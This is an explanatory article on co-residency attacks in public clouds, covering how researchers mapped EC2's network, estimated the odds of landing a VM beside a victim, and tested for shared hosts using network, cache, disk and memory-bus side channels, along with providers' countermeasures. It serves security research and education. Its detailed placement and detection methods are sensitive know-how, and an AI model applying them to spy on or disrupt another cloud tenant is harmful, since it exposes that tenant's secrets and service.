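# Co-residency attacks on public clouds: how attackers placed virtual machines beside a victim and how providers made it harder

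## What a co-residency attack is and what it must achieve

In a co-residency attack, one customer of a public cloud tries to run a program on the same physical server as another customer, in order to spy on that customer or slow it down. The attack is possible because cloud providers routinely put several customers on one server, and it needs no stolen password or bug in the victim's software. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that an ordinary customer of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) could deliberately get onto a victim's server for a few dollars. Whether the attack can still work depends mostly on how the provider assigns customers to servers.

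### How a cloud shares its servers

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer with its own operating system. On EC2, a VM is called an instance. The physical server it runs on is the host. A program called the hypervisor runs several VMs on one host and controls their access to memory and devices, so that each behaves like a separate computer. The customers who share a provider's infrastructure are its tenants. Two tenants' workloads are co-resident, or co-located in some papers, when they run on the same host at the same time.

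The separation is incomplete because VMs on the same host share some hardware. According to AWS (Amazon Web Services, which runs EC2), each EC2 instance has its own processor capacity, memory and local storage but shares the network and disk subsystem with the other instances on its host. VMs can also share processor caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. When one VM fills a shared cache, it pushes out its neighbour's data, and the neighbour's next read takes measurably longer. On EC2, Ristenpart and colleagues found that this delay grew with the traffic reaching a co-resident web server.

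A customer chooses roughly where a VM runs, but not which host it runs on. The broadest choice is the region, a physical location that contains several availability zones. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a zone as one or more data centers with their own power and networking. EC2 had two regions with three zones each in 2009, and by September 2026 AWS counted 39 regions and 124 zones. The customer also picks an instance type, which is a fixed bundle of processor cores, memory and storage. In 2009 there were five types for Linux. The smallest cost ten cents an hour, and Ristenpart and colleagues estimated that one host could hold eight instances of that type.

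Software called a scheduler then chooses which host will run the VM. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's scheduler, Borg, does this. Borg first discards every host that lacks room or fails a hard requirement. It then scores the remaining hosts on a series of business goals, such as spreading work across machines that are unlikely to fail together, and on how tightly the VM would fit.

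*Protean* (Hadary, Marshall and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft Azure's scheduler, which follows a similar pattern with about a hundred rules. It first selects the best 8 to 16 clusters, which are groups of around a thousand identical machines. Within those clusters, it prefers machines that already run something and machines that the new VM would come closest to filling. It picks at random only among the few best candidates.

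Providers pack VMs carefully for financial reasons. Most customers need far less than a whole server. Hadary and colleagues examined two Azure zones and found that nearly nine in ten VMs had four cores or fewer. In the zone whose hardware they list, most machines had 24 cores or more. Giving each tenant its own machine would leave most of the hardware idle. Even when tenants share machines, careless packing wastes capacity, which *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) and others call fragmentation. For instance, a host with free memory but no free cores cannot take another VM, so the provider earns nothing from the spare memory.

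Hadary and colleagues estimated that, at Azure's scale, a 1% reduction in fragmentation can save about $100 million a year. Ling and colleagues estimated that a lasting increase of one percentage point in empty hosts is equivalent to about 1% of a cluster's capacity. Google wants those empty hosts for very large VMs and for maintenance. Providers therefore have good reason to place different customers' VMs on the same host, and to do so according to set rules.

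### Who the attacker is

In their threat model, which defines who attacks and with what powers, Ristenpart and colleagues assume that the provider can be trusted. They exclude dishonest employees, attacks on the software that manages the cloud, and ordinary break-ins over the network, which the victim would face anywhere. The attacker is another customer, who opens an account, pays the bill and can run many instances. The cloud gives this customer an added power, the chance to share hardware with the victim.

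Their model includes two kinds of attacker. Some want any victim from a large set, such as several hundred web shops running the same software, while others want one particular company. Both use the same method, but targeting a particular company costs more and takes longer. The arithmetic below shows how much.

Later work has mostly kept this model and adjusted the attacker's resources. In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) assume an attacker who has no inside knowledge of the scheduler and can use as many accounts as needed. They limit the attacker's budget, since no provider could stop an attacker with unlimited money. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) apply the same assumptions to serverless platforms, where a customer uploads a small program and the provider decides when and where to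 run copies of it. The attacker in *Kumo* (2026), a simulator for such platforms, sends only valid requests, cannot see where they run, and repeats them to raise the odds of sharing a machine with the victim.

The provider is assumed to be trustworthy as much for convenience as on evidence. A dishonest provider could read its customers' data without a co-residency attack. The threat model covers only the danger that customers of an honest, competent provider still face from a dishonest customer on the same physical machine.

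### Placement and extraction

Ristenpart and colleagues divide the attack into placement, which puts the attacker's VM on the victim's host, and extraction, which gets information out of the victim. Extraction usually relies on a side channel, a leak through shared hardware or timing that needs no cooperation from the victim. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues attacked a neighbouring VM on Google Cloud and read the secret key that protected its web server's encrypted traffic, in 15 hours on average. The same technique got no customer data on AWS. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) describes an effect on AMD processors through which one VM could infer another's recently used memory bit by bit. An attacker who doesn't want secrets can instead overload the shared hardware to slow the victim down.

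Neither result involved finding a victim in a cloud. Hertogh and colleagues owned both VMs and rented the whole host they ran on, so that no stranger's data was at risk. Google and AWS confirmed to them that shared hosts run the same hardware and software, so the same leak exists there. Placing a VM on the same host as a chosen victim is a separate problem. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bit of a Close Talker* that most side-channel research covers only the final theft and neglects the steps that lead up to it.

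Placement breaks down into three tasks, and the attacker has to manage all of them.

**Locating the victim.** The attacker needs to know the victim's region and zone, and preferably its instance type, to request a VM that could land on the same host. According to Ling and colleagues, Google keeps separate pools of hosts for separate VM families, so the attacker must request the victim's family, which limits placement to that family's pool. On Azure, each cluster supports most VM types, so knowing the type rules out fewer hosts.

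**Launching VMs.** The attacker cannot choose a specific host but can choose how many VMs to start, of what type, where and when. Varadarajan and colleagues call a set of these choices a launch strategy. One of their examples is to make the victim add VMs, then start 20 instances ten minutes later. Many websites add VMs automatically when traffic rises, so an attacker who floods such a site with requests can cause new victim VMs to appear at a known moment. Timing matters if the scheduler tends to place VMs launched close together in time on the same hosts, which is called placement locality.

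Providers do not tell customers which other customers share their host, so the attacker needs a co-residency test, a measurement that differs when two VMs share a host. Without one, the attacker cannot tell which VMs to keep and may spend days extracting the wrong company's secrets. The test also has to be quick, because the attacker may have to run it on every VM launched.

Shao and colleagues add a step before the launch, in which the attacker makes trial submissions to learn how the scheduler behaves. On a serverless platform, which gives customers little control over where their code runs, that knowledge provides much of what the attacker needs to locate the victim.

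A provider can interfere with any of the three tasks. Ristenpart and colleagues suggested hiding internal network addresses and blocking the simplest tests for co-residency, but expected such measures only to slow a dedicated attacker. The only complete remedy they saw was to let customers pay for hosts that nobody else uses.

### What chance alone would give

To judge whether an attacker is clever or merely lucky, one needs to know how often blind launching would succeed. Varadarajan and colleagues supply a benchmark for this, a hypothetical scheduler that places every VM uniformly at random. Suppose a data center has N hosts and the victim's v VMs occupy v different ones. A single attacker VM then misses all of them with probability 1 − v/N. The scheduler places each VM independently, so all a of the attacker's VMs miss with probability (1 − v/N)^a, and the chance of at least one hit is

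1 − (1 − v/N)^a.

Setting this equal to a desired success rate S and taking logarithms gives the number of VMs the attacker must launch:

a = ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − v/N).

The benchmark deliberately favours the attacker. Its hosts have unlimited capacity, whereas a real host can fill up and have no room for the attacker's virtual machines. Varadarajan and colleagues also set the number of hosts, N, at 1,000, although the smallest reported EC2 data centers had about 50,000 servers. They say that a cloud has a placement vulnerability if some launch strategy succeeds more often there than it would under this benchmark.

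Their setting has 1,000 hosts, ten victim VMs and ten attacker VMs. Each attacker VM misses with probability 0.99, so all ten miss with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904, and the attacker has roughly a 10% chance of placing at least one VM beside a victim. That is a decent chance for a small outlay, but this attacker accepts any of ten targets, and the data center is much smaller than most.

With 50,000 hosts and a single victim VM, 20 attacker VMs have about a 0.04% chance, or one in 2,500, of sharing its host. Reaching a 40% chance would take ln(0.6) / ln(1 − 1/50,000), or about 25,500 VMs. This formula allows two of the attacker's VMs to land on the same host. If the scheduler forced them all onto different hosts, the attacker would still need 20,000.

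| Hosts (N) | Victim VMs (v) | Chance of a hit with 20 attacker VMs | Attacker VMs for a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 18% | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2% | 511 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.04% | about 25,500 |
| 100 | 1 | 18% | 51 |

Both sizes of data center are realistic. Hadary and colleagues report that Azure's smaller zones have around a thousand machines and its larger ones over a hundred thousand.

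The rent alone for 25,500 VMs is not prohibitive. One hour costs about $660 at $0.026 per VM, the lowest hourly price that Varadarajan and colleagues found in the three clouds they studied. Their cost formula multiplies the number of VMs by the hourly price and by the time it takes to test them all. At 3.85 seconds per test, the fastest average they measured, running 25,500 tests in a row takes about 27 hours and costs about $18,000 if every VM stays on to the end. An attacker could save most of this by shutting down each VM as soon as it fails the test.

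The scale of the operation is the harder part. In 2009, EC2 limited each account to 20 running instances by default, so launching the whole fleet at once would have taken more than 1,200 accounts. The attacker would also have to test for co-residency with the victim thousands of times, and might have to start over if the victim's VM restarted on another host. A rich and patient attacker might accept this for a 40% chance. For anyone else, attacking one victim in a large cloud is practical only if the attacker can narrow the search or if placement isn't completely random.

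Narrowing the search works because the number of VMs needed falls almost in proportion to the number of candidate hosts. An attacker who narrows 50,000 hosts to 1,000 needs 511 VMs for the same 40% chance, and one who narrows them to 100 needs only 51.

The schedulers that Google and Microsoft describe do not place VMs at random, as the benchmark does. They rank hosts by fixed rules, and Hadary and colleagues note that the state of Azure's machines changes slowly from one request to the next. Two similar requests made a few minutes apart may therefore produce much the same ranking, which an attacker who knows when the victim launched could exploit. On EC2 in 2008, Ristenpart and colleagues used 20 VMs per attempt and landed one beside a single, recently launched victim about 40% of the time. Random placement would give an attacker those odds only in a data center of about 40 hosts.

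## Mapping a cloud's network to locate a victim, and the changes that limited it

Those 20 VMs had a chance of landing beside the victim only because they ran in its availability zone and had its instance type. With three zones and five types, an attacker who knew neither faced 15 combinations. Ristenpart and colleagues found that a victim's internal network address revealed both. They worked out which of the provider's internal addresses belonged to which zone and type, a method they called cloud cartography. Amazon has since closed off most of what the method relied on, chiefly by giving each customer a private network.

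### Building the 2008 map

Every EC2 instance had an external IP address, which computers on the internet used to reach it, and an internal one, such as 10.252.146.52, which other instances could use. All customers shared the same internal network. Engineers who run a large network usually hand out addresses in contiguous blocks, because this makes traffic easier to route. Ristenpart and colleagues therefore guessed that each zone would have its own blocks, and perhaps each instance type too.

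The researchers began by surveying public servers on EC2. They used internet registration records to identify EC2's blocks of external addresses, then surveyed the three blocks that contained addresses they had already seen on instances. Together, these blocks held 57,344 addresses. From a computer outside EC2, the researchers tried to connect to each address on port 80, used for ordinary web traffic, and port 443, used for encrypted web traffic. They got responses from 11,315 addresses on port 80 and 8,375 on port 443, and many servers responded on both.

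The survey produced external addresses, but the map required internal ones. Ristenpart and colleagues got these from EC2's own Domain Name System (DNS) servers, which translate names into addresses. Looking up an instance's public name from outside EC2 returned its external address, but the same lookup from inside EC2 returned the internal address that instances used to talk to each other over Amazon's own network. Any customer with a ten-cent instance could make these queries, and because they went to Amazon's servers, the owner of the machine being looked up had no reason to notice. The researchers looked up every server that had responded and obtained 14,054 distinct internal addresses.

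To find out what those addresses meant, they used one account to launch 20 instances for each of the 15 combinations of zone and instance type, 300 in all, and noted each instance's internal address. The zones' addresses didn't overlap. Instances in Zone 3, for example, had addresses that began with 10.252 or fell in certain blocks beginning with 10.253. Within a zone, the addresses of instances of the same type also clustered together.

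To check whether this pattern was peculiar to one account, the researchers shut down the first account's instances, waited 39 hours, and launched 100 more in Zone 3 from a second account. Fifty-five of the new instances received addresses that the first account's instances had used, and no address went to more than one instance type. Both results fit the researchers' assumption that Amazon tied internal addresses permanently to physical machines.

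Their own instances still covered only a small part of the network. To fill in the rest, they worked with blocks of 256 consecutive addresses, called /24s because the addresses in each block share their first 24 bits. A /16 contains 65,536 addresses. They pooled data from 4,499 instances, including many launched for other experiments.

They also used a special VM called Dom0. Under Xen, the hypervisor that EC2 used, each host ran a Dom0 that managed the customers' VMs and forwarded their network traffic. Dom0 was visible in a traceroute, a standard diagnostic that lists the machines, or hops, a packet passes through.

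From these data, Ristenpart and colleagues derived four rules for labelling a block:

1. All addresses in a /16 belong to the same zone.
2. A /24 takes the type of any sampled instance in it. If the samples have different types, the block gets all of those types and is ambiguous.
3. A /24 with one Dom0 address in it contains only Dom0 addresses. It takes the type of the instance that the Dom0 serves.
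4. Every /24 between one Dom0 block and the next takes the type of the earlier Dom0 block.

The fourth rule let them label blocks that contained none of their instances. It worked because Amazon gave the Dom0s addresses just before those of the VMs they served, so a Dom0 block marked the start of a run of blocks with the same instance type.

The rules gave a single zone and a single type to 723 of the 869 blocks in the data, or 83%. Another 23 blocks got one zone and two types, and 123 got no label because the researchers had no samples from those parts of the network. Amazon published no list to check the labels against. The researchers reported only that they had not yet found an instance that contradicted a label, which is stronger evidence for blocks where they launched often than for blocks that only the fourth rule covered.

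### What the map was worth to an attacker

An attacker who had the map needed only one DNS query to locate a victim. Ristenpart and colleagues give the example of an instance with the external address 75.101.210.100 and the internal address 10.252.146.52. The first rule places the instance in Zone 3, because 10.252 belonged to that zone. The label on the block 10.252.146 would then give the instance type.

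Mapping the network saved an attacker many wasted launches. A VM in the wrong zone could never share the victim's host, and in 2008 neither could a VM of the wrong type, because each host apparently took only one type. If all 15 pairs of zone and type had been equally likely, an attacker trying them in turn would have needed eight tries on average to reach the right one. The real saving was probably smaller, since the smallest type was the most popular and a sensible attacker would have started there.

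An attacker willing to accept any of many victims could use the map to find the combination of zone and instance type with the most targets. According to the map, 1,686 of 6,577 public web servers on EC2 were in Zone 3 and used the smallest instance type.

The map didn't show which host a victim was on, although very close addresses were a hint that two virtual machines shared one. It also depended on two features of EC2 that Amazon could change: the fixed link between addresses and hardware, and the DNS lookup. Ristenpart and colleagues suggested giving each account its own view of the internal addresses, and noted that reassigning addresses would make the network harder to run. Even if Amazon hid the addresses, an attacker could still triangulate the victim's position by measuring travel times or tracing routes from several points.

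### Amazon's response

Amazon responded in September 2009, two months before the paper appeared at a conference. It announced in an AWS security bulletin, *MIT and UC San Diego Researchers Publish Report* (2009), that it was rolling out safeguards against the cartography techniques. It called the paper's side-channel attacks hypothetical and said they came from a laboratory setup that did not match EC2.

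That description fits only part of the work. Ristenpart and colleagues tested their keystroke-timing attack on their own machines, but they measured cache load and a neighbour's web traffic on live EC2 instances. The bulletin also recommended two-step login and regular changes of access keys, which protect an account from theft but do not affect who shares its host.

MIT Technology Review's *Vulnerability Seen in Amazon's Cloud-Computing* (2009) reported that by late October an Amazon spokesperson said the safeguards were complete but would not explain them, citing security. Eran Tromer, who co-wrote the paper, repeated its advice to let customers avoid sharing servers.

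Amazon kept its changes secret, so others had to discover them by measurement. *Network-Based Secret Communication in Clouds* (Ullrich, Zseby and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, reports that providers disabled classic diagnostic tools such as traceroute after the 2009 paper, and that several filtered some or all ping messages.

Disabling these tools did not fully hide the network. *Cloudoscopy* (Herzberg, Shulman and colleagues, 2013) had already examined how to find services and map topology in clouds, and the survey explains how to count the hops to a victim without replies from the routers in between. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The attacker sends the victim a series of connection requests, raising the starting value each time. The lowest value that gets a reply is the distance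 in hops. A provider would find this hard to block because the packets are ordinary connection requests.

Ullrich and colleagues also describe a way to match external and internal addresses without DNS. The attacker keeps a connection open to the victim's external address while another of the attacker's machines floods one internal address after another. If the connection slows down during a flood, the two addresses belong to the same VM. This is far noisier than a lookup, and the attacker needs a good idea of which internal addresses to try. Ullrich and colleagues thought a provider could easily stop the DNS leak by returning external addresses to everyone, though internal traffic would then take a longer path. They expected the flooding method to be harder to prevent.

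### What had changed on EC2 by 2015

*A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2015) gives the most detailed account of Amazon's changes. Xu, Wang and Wu scanned EC2's US East region, in northern Virginia, every 20 minutes for 15 days. They then looked up the responding machines from inside EC2, much as Ristenpart and colleagues had done. The lookup still returned internal addresses for instances on the shared network, so Amazon's 2009 safeguards, whatever they were, had not blocked this step of the mapping. But the region had grown enormously, and every scan found more than 650,000 live instances.

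Internal addresses and route traces had become less informative. Dom0 no longer appeared in any trace, which removed both the quickest test for a shared host and the landmarks that two of the four labelling rules depended on.

The traces also became harder to interpret. In measurements from May 2013 that Xu and colleagues cite, instances one hop apart were on the same host, and instances two hops apart were in the same rack, a cabinet of servers that usually share a network switch. Instances in different racks were typically four or six hops apart. Xu and colleagues later found a small instance with more than 60 neighbours one hop away, far too many for one machine. When they tested several one-hop pairs with a covert channel, most turned out to be on different hosts. EC2 was evidently leaving the rack's switch out of some traces. About 34% of paths had an odd number of hops, whereas in 2013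 almost all had an even number.

In 76% of paths, at least one hop appeared only as a row of stars, meaning the trace did not identify the device at that point. Xu and colleagues could not tell how much of this was deliberate, since some kinds of switch never appear in a trace. But traceroute still worked on EC2 in some form, as they used it to trace routes to the more than 650,000 instances on their list. The first hop often revealed the switch of the rack where a trace began, and they used such clues to identify 109 separate racks.

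Address assignment had also become less regular. Over the 15 days, Xu and colleagues recorded 103,242 changes in the pairing of external and internal addresses, among roughly a million addresses of each kind. These changes are limited evidence of a new policy, because EC2 by default released both addresses when a customer stopped an instance, and more than 15,000 instances changed between consecutive scans.

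The mixing of instance types is better evidence. Some small instances had internal addresses that smaller "micro" instances had used before, which Ristenpart and colleagues had never seen. Xu and colleagues also found five pairs of instances of different types on the same host. Addresses still clustered by zone and type, but much more loosely than in 2008. A map drawn by the old rules would probably have contained many more ambiguous blocks and gone out of date sooner.

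Xu and colleagues suggest that Amazon mixed the types to reduce fragmentation. If so, the extra difficulty for attackers was a side effect of packing VMs more efficiently.

### Why private networks hide the address but not the host

The virtual private cloud (VPC) was a bigger change. It is a logically isolated network for one customer, with its own internal addresses and routing rules. Amazon launched the service in 2009. According to AWS's *EC2-Classic Networking is Retiring* (2021), customers who opened an account after December 4, 2013 could use only VPCs unless they asked AWS support for access to the older network.

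A VPC stops the 2008 method at the step where the attacker translates a victim's external address into an internal one, because DNS gives other customers only the external address. Learning the internal address some other way wouldn't help much, since it comes from the customer's private range and its digits no longer correspond to Amazon's zones and hardware. The flooding method also fails, because the attacker cannot send traffic to an internal address in someone else's VPC.

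A VPC controls which addresses a VM has and which traffic can reach it, but the scheduler assigns the VM to a physical host. VMs from two different VPCs can end up on the same host. Network isolation doesn't block a side channel through a shared cache, because that channel doesn't use the network.

At the time of the scans, most visible instances lacked even this protection. Xu and colleagues counted a live instance as part of a VPC if DNS did not return its internal address. They found about 116,000 such instances on average, or 17% of the total. The true share was higher because their scan missed VPC instances without an external address.

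They then checked what an attacker could learn from route traces to and from a VPC:

| Route of the trace | What the trace shows |
|---|---|
| Within one VPC, to an internal address | One hop, straight to the destination |
| Within one VPC, to an external address | Two hops, the first hidden |
| Between two VPCs | Always two hops, the first hidden |
| From a VPC to the older shared network | The full number of hops, the first two hidden |
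| From the older shared network to a VPC | The full number of hops, the last two before the destination hidden |

Traces between VPCs gave no clue to physical distance, so Xu and colleagues located instances inside VPCs using two measurements from traces between a VPC and the shared network. The number of hops was intact in these traces and gave a clue to physical distance, while the total travel time varied with the zone and type of the instance at the other end.

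They worked with three zones and six instance types, which makes 18 combinations. For each combination, they measured the average travel time from a VPC instance of that kind to instances of all 18 kinds on the shared network. The result was a profile of 18 numbers. To locate an unknown target, they placed one reference instance of each kind on the shared network and measured the travel time from each to the target. This gave another 18 numbers, which they compared with every stored profile. Their measure was cosine similarity. For a target's measurements x and a stored profile b, it is

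cos(x, b) = (x₁b₁ + x₂b₂ + … + x₁₈b₁₈) / (|x| |b|),

where |x| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. A value of 1 means that the two lists have the same proportions. The method assigns the target to the zone and type with the highest value.

Some of the data Xu and colleagues print, with six travel times per profile, shows how this works. A micro instance in the first zone was 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds from the three kinds of instance in its own zone and 2.2 to 2.3 milliseconds from the three in another. On these six numbers, its similarity is 0.998 to a small instance in its own zone but only 0.82 to a micro instance in the other. Zones are easy to tell apart, but types within a zone differ by around a tenth of a millisecond, so most of the method's mistakes were presumably in identifying the type.

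Xu and colleagues tested the method on 360 VPC instances, 20 for each combination of zone and instance type. It identified both correctly about 78% of the time, while a random guess would be right less than 6% of the time. The number of correct results varied by combination, from 12 out of 20 to all 20.

They then launched VMs of the kind they had inferred, also inside a VPC, and used network measurements to discard those unlikely to share the target's host. They kept a VM only if it was the same number of hops as the target from every reference instance and its travel time to the target was shorter than 99.9% of the times they had measured to other VPC instances. Together the two filters removed more than 99% of the VMs. About one in six of the remaining VMs were on the target's host.

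In the full attack, Xu and colleagues placed VMs beside 18 of 40 targets, all of them their own instances, and a single target could require more than 1,000 VMs. The result confirms that EC2 put VMs from different VPCs on the same host and that an attacker could sometimes cause this deliberately. It also confirms the expectation from 2009 that attackers who could no longer read addresses would turn to timing and routes.

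### After the older network closed

The method's weakness was that its 18 reference instances had to be on the older, shared network, because a trace between two VPCs always shows two hops. An attacker who opened an account after December 2013 normally couldn't create instances there.

Amazon then closed the older network, by then called EC2-Classic. The company had expected to finish moving customers by August 15, 2022, but the last instance shut down on August 15, 2023, according to *Farewell EC2-Classic, it's been swell* (2023), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. The 2008 map described that network and the 2015 inference depended on it, so neither works on EC2 in its original form.

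The timing half of the newer method might still work. Xu and colleagues found that travel times between two VPCs were steadier than those between a VPC and the older network, so an attacker could try to build the same kind of profile from reference instances in several VPCs. It is unclear how well this would separate zones and instance types today, because all six types in the original tests belong to families that Amazon had advised customers to replace by 2021, and the network has grown and changed since those tests.

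Some later research used similar language for a different problem. *How Cloud Traffic Goes Hiding* (Yeganeh, Durairajan and colleagues, 2019) studied the links between Amazon's network and other companies' networks. CAIDA's *Cloud Cartography Proposal* describes a project, begun in 2021, that reused the name "cloud cartography" for research on measuring the modern internet. Neither was about locating a particular VM within a data center. It is uncertain whether anyone has published a method for doing so on current networks.

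Other providers had made mapping difficult early on. Xu and colleagues note that the cloud providers Azure and Rackspace let customers choose names that were not derived from an instance's address, and that both prohibited network probing. Xu and colleagues considered the ban too strict, since customers need route traces to diagnose faults in their own systems. As a compromise, they proposed showing part of each path but always hiding the hops nearest the two ends, which identify a rack. They also questioned Amazon's practice of publishing all its external address ranges, because modern tools can scan a whole region in under a minute per port.

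Customers can still get some location information from the provider. Amazon gives each zone a name, such as us-west-2a, and an identifier, such as usw2-az2. The name can refer to different zones in different accounts, but the identifier refers to the same zone for every customer, so two companies that want to put their systems in the same zone can compare identifiers. An attacker who knows the identifier of a victim's zone can choose the same zone, but the victim's network address doesn't reveal it.

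Since November 2023, Amazon has also shown some customers where their instances sit in the network. AWS's *Introducing the Instance Topology API for ML and HPC workloads* (2023) announced this. The feature is for people who run large computing jobs, including machine learning, and want closely cooperating instances near each other. It launched with ten instance families in nine regions. For each instance, it lists three or four network nodes, from the top of the network down to the node the instance connects to. Two instances with the same bottom node are physically close, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works*.

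In some ways this is more than Xu and colleagues could extract from their traces, and Amazon now provides it on request. It is of limited use to an attacker, because AWS's *DescribeInstanceTopology* specifies that customers can query only their own instances. The nodes are also much coarser than hosts. NVIDIA's *AWS Topology Provider*, the documentation for a tool that uses the feature, describes each node as a group of physical switches. An attacker renting a supported instance type could check how widely their own VMs are spread across a zone, but would need another way to tell whether any of them is near the victim.

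## Testing whether two virtual machines share a host

In 2008, an EC2 customer needed at most two network packets to find out whether their VM shared a host with the victim's. By 2015 that check no longer worked, and researchers turned to the memory hardware that VMs on one host still shared. They slowed it down from one VM and looked for the effect in another. This worked on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure. Processor makers have since given cloud providers a way to block this test, but it is unclear whether the large clouds use it.

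### Three network clues and a slow disk

Ristenpart and colleagues found three signs that two EC2 instances shared a host. The most reliable was a matching address for Dom0, the host's management VM. Attackers could read their own Dom0's address from the first hop of any outgoing route trace, and the victim's from the last hop before the victim in a trace to it.

Another sign was a short round trip between two VMs, because the hypervisor often passed packets directly between VMs on the same host. The third sign was that their internal addresses were close together. A host held up to eight small instances with consecutive addresses, so the addresses of any two differed by at most seven.

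The first packet in a series usually took about ten times as long to make the round trip as the rest, so the researchers sent ten packets and ignored the first. The median round trip was 0.242 milliseconds between co-resident instances, 0.436 and 0.550 milliseconds to two control instances elsewhere in the same zone, and more than one millisecond to controls in other zones. These medians differ clearly, but they don't show how often a single measurement would mislead an attacker.

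To check these signs, the researchers built a covert channel through the hard disk, which could only carry a signal between VMs on the same machine. The sending VM read from random places on the disk to keep the disk busy when it wanted to send a 1, and did nothing to send a 0. The receiving VM timed its own reads and counted slow ones as 1s and fast ones as 0s.

In each of three rounds, Ristenpart and colleagues launched 20 instances from each of two accounts and picked out every pair with the same Dom0, for a total of 31 pairs. They sent a five-bit message in both directions within each pair, and 60 of the 62 messages arrived intact. The other two had one wrong bit each, and in both cases the message in the opposite direction was correct.

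A random guess would get all five bits right only one time in 32, so a matching Dom0 almost certainly meant a shared host. The researchers could not tell whether the check missed any shared hosts, because they sent no messages between instances with different Dom0s.

The disk channel was useless to an attacker as a test because it required control of both VMs. It was also slow. At the reported rate of 0.0005 bits per second, a five-bit message would take nearly three hours. The attacker could instead use the Dom0 check, which worked on a stranger's VM and sent only two packets, so it was unlikely to attract attention.

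### Watching the cache while the victim works

Ristenpart and colleagues foresaw that a provider might hide Dom0, so they also tried a test that did not depend on the layout of the network. The attacker's VM fills much of the processor's cache with its own data and waits for the hypervisor to run another VM. It then times how long it takes to read the data again. The read takes longer if another VM on the same host has been busy.

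A slow read shows only that some neighbour is busy. To find out whether that neighbour is the victim, the attacker makes the victim busy. In the experiment, the attacking VM took 100 readings over about 12 seconds and paused for ten seconds. It then took another 100 while a third computer sent requests from 100 simulated users to the target's website.

The researchers tried this on three pairs of live EC2 instances. The readings were clearly higher during the requests in the two co-resident pairs and hardly changed in the third, whose instances were on different hosts. Three pairs are too few to estimate an error rate. The test also works only if the attacker can predict or control the victim's load, which is possible with a public web server but may not be with a private database.

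Cache measurements also depend heavily on how the hypervisor shares out processor time. In *An Exploration of L2 Cache Covert Channels in Virtualized Environments* (2011), Xu, Bailey and colleagues built a faster version of the 2009 cache channel in their laboratory. It carried 215 bits per second with about 5% errors, but only because both VMs stayed on the same processor core. When the receiver also slept briefly before each bit, as in the 2009 design, the rate on the same machines fell to about 30 bits per second. EC2's hypervisor moved small instances among four cores, so an attacker couldn't count on sharing one with the victim for long.

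### Why the early tests failed by 2015

Varadarajan and colleagues reviewed these methods for EC2, Google Compute Engine and Azure in 2015 and concluded that none was still reliable. Because of private networks, VMs of different tenants had to reach each other through public addresses. Packets sent that way apparently travelled through the data center's network even when both VMs were on the same host. On all three clouds, round trips between co-resident VMs were no longer clearly shorter than those between VMs on different hosts.

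Shared disks had become rarer too. Many EC2 instance types had no local disk, and Google and Azure offered only solid-state drives. These drives have no moving arm, so competing reads delay each other much less.

Attackers could still use the cache to test for co-residency, but many hosts now had two processor packages, which are separate chips in separate sockets. Each package has its own last-level cache, the largest cache on the chip, which all its cores share. If two VMs run on different packages of the same host, they don't share a last-level cache, and a cache test will miss them.

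İnci (2019), in *Micro-architectural Threats to Modern Computing Systems*, repeated the 2009 tests on 80 EC2 instances and found that Amazon had made them ineffective. The instances shared only four first-hop addresses, and instances on the same host had different ones. Internal and external addresses did not show which instances shared a host either. Ping times tended to be shorter between instances on the same host but varied too much to identify them.

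For the disk test, İnci made all the instances write to disk at the same moment. Co-resident instances slowed by only 2 to 3%, probably because EC2 limited how fast each instance could use the disk. Amazon had also hidden or faked details that neighbours could have compared, such as serial numbers and temperature readings. But the clocks of co-resident instances drifted in step, an unintended clue that researchers later exploited on serverless platforms.

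Network measurements could still reduce the number of candidate VMs. Xu, Wang and Wu used them this way in their attack on private networks, but most of the VMs that passed their filters were on the wrong host, so an attacker needed a more decisive test to confirm that two VMs shared a host.

### Slowing down a whole host's memory

Varadarajan and colleagues based their test on the path to main memory, which VMs share even when they run on different processor packages. The test exploits a slow special case of atomic operations on x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. An atomic operation reads a value, changes it and writes it back without interference from other cores. Processors handle memory in small blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long. When a value lies within one line, the processor can protect that line alone, but when it straddles two, the processor may briefly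 lock the memory bus, which carries data to and from main memory, and make other cores wait.

In the test, one VM (the sender) performs these straddling operations continuously. The other (the receiver) measures its own memory speed, first with the sender idle and then with it active. If the receiver's memory slows by more than a set threshold, the two VMs share a host.

The researchers wrote two kinds of receiver. One timed 10,000 reads, arranged so that the cache could not supply any of the data. The other counted how many straddling operations of its own it could complete. The second kind was less sensitive but did not require any knowledge of the cache's layout. On the researchers' own machines, the slowdowns were:

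| Processor | Position of the two VMs | Slowdown of memory reads | Slowdown of straddling operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon E5645 | Same package | 3.51 times | 1.79 times |
| Intel Xeon X5650 | Same package | 3.61 times | 1.77 times |
| Intel Xeon X5650 | Different packages | 3.46 times | 1.55 times |

The reads slowed down about 3.5 times, and placing the VMs on different processor packages made almost no difference. The test therefore finds co-resident VMs that a cache test would miss. A single run took a tenth of a second.

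Measurements are noisier in a public cloud than in a laboratory because other tenants use the memory too. Varadarajan and colleagues alternated between measuring with the sender idle and with it active, so that noise would affect both about equally. They took ten samples of each and counted two VMs as co-resident only if the mean and the median both showed a slowdown above the threshold.

The researchers first set the slowdown threshold at 1.5 times. They raised it to 2 for EC2 and Google, where that value clearly separated co-resident pairs from the rest, but kept it at 1.5 for Azure because slowdowns there were smaller.

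On Intel hosts, the memory reads alone were enough to tell whether two virtual machines shared a host. Azure's AMD hosts were harder to test because the result depended heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. They suggested that AMD's different cache design or its handling of locked operations might be responsible. On these hosts, they counted a pair as co-resident if either receiver slowed down by a factor of more than 1.5.

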